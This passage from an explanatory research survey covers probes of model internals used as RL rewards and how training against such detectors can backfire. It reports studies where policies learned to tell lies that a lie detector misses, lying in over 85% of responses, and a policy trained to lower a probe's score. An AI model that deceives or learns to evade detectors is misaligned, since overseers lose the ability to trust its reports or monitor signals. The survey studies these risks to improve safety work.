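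The system's reward comes from inside a model, but as in RLHF, it is a prediction of an evaluator's judgment. The probes learned what to reward from Gemini's judgments of Gemma's text, and running them takes little compute. An ordinary reward model for language is usually a language model with a small scoring layer on top, so it also turns activations into a score. The main difference is that training a reward model normally changes the whole network, while fitting a probe leaves the network as it was. Prasad and colleagues hope this restriction gives the probe fewer ways to learn the wrong thing.

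Other work uses probes in the same way. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fitted a probe to predict whether a response meets each item in a list of criteria. The probe that supplied the training reward needed only 500 responses and 3,766 labels, which cost about $2.43. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) rewarded a model for writing training tasks that a probe scored highly. It found that a probe's accuracy and calibration (how well its probabilities match the results) weren't enough to predict whether training would succeed. The Meta and Yale experiment had found the same problem with AI judges that read text.

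Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens also reports the opposite approach, training what a model says in order to change its internals. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared more often in the lens. Removing the representations of those words undid most of the improvement.

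### When training weakens the detector

A policy can hack a reward based on activations just as it can hack one based on outputs. If a detector is used to penalize lies, the policy can earn a higher reward by becoming honest or by telling lies that the detector misses. In the second case, the detector flags fewer lies although the policy still lies, and developers can no longer rely on the detector to find them.

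Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied which of these happens. They simulated evaluators who prefer a lie unless something alerts them to it. A probe flagged suspicious responses, which then went to a more careful evaluator. This setup is close to ordinary RLHF, with a probe of the model's internals to help the evaluator. An undetected lie was worth 2 points, an honest answer 1 point and a detected lie −1.

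If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

so an honest answer earns more once the detector catches over a third of them. But as in Byrnes's argument, a policy scores highest of all if it tells only the lies that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave found that, under some conditions, reinforcement learning produced policies that lied in more than 85% of responses and evaded the detector. But a more accurate detector, or a stronger KL penalty for moving away from an honest starting model, led to honest policies. Training on a fixed set of responses, which gives a policy less chance to discover new kinds of lies, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detector accuracy. The study used small models and counted only statements that contradicted information in the prompt, so these rates may not hold for larger models or subtler forms of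 deception.

Prasad and colleagues tried to reduce the risk by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so the policy couldn't raise its score only by changing its own activations. The policy could still have learned to write text that misled the probes, but it didn't seem to in their experiment. They acknowledge that this could change with more training.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) compares penalties with screening, which removes flagged outputs from the training calculation. Screening doesn't directly penalize the policy for flagged outputs, but training still reinforces any reward hacking that goes undetected.

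*A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) includes experiments on a policy trained to lower a probe's score. After that training, a low score on the probe can't by itself establish that the policy behaves well. Shah and colleagues similarly warn that training against an interpretability method makes it untrustworthy as evidence of safety. Developers who want to use internal signals both in training and as evidence of safety would therefore need to keep some detectors out of training, and to check that learning to evade one detector doesn't also help the model evade the others.
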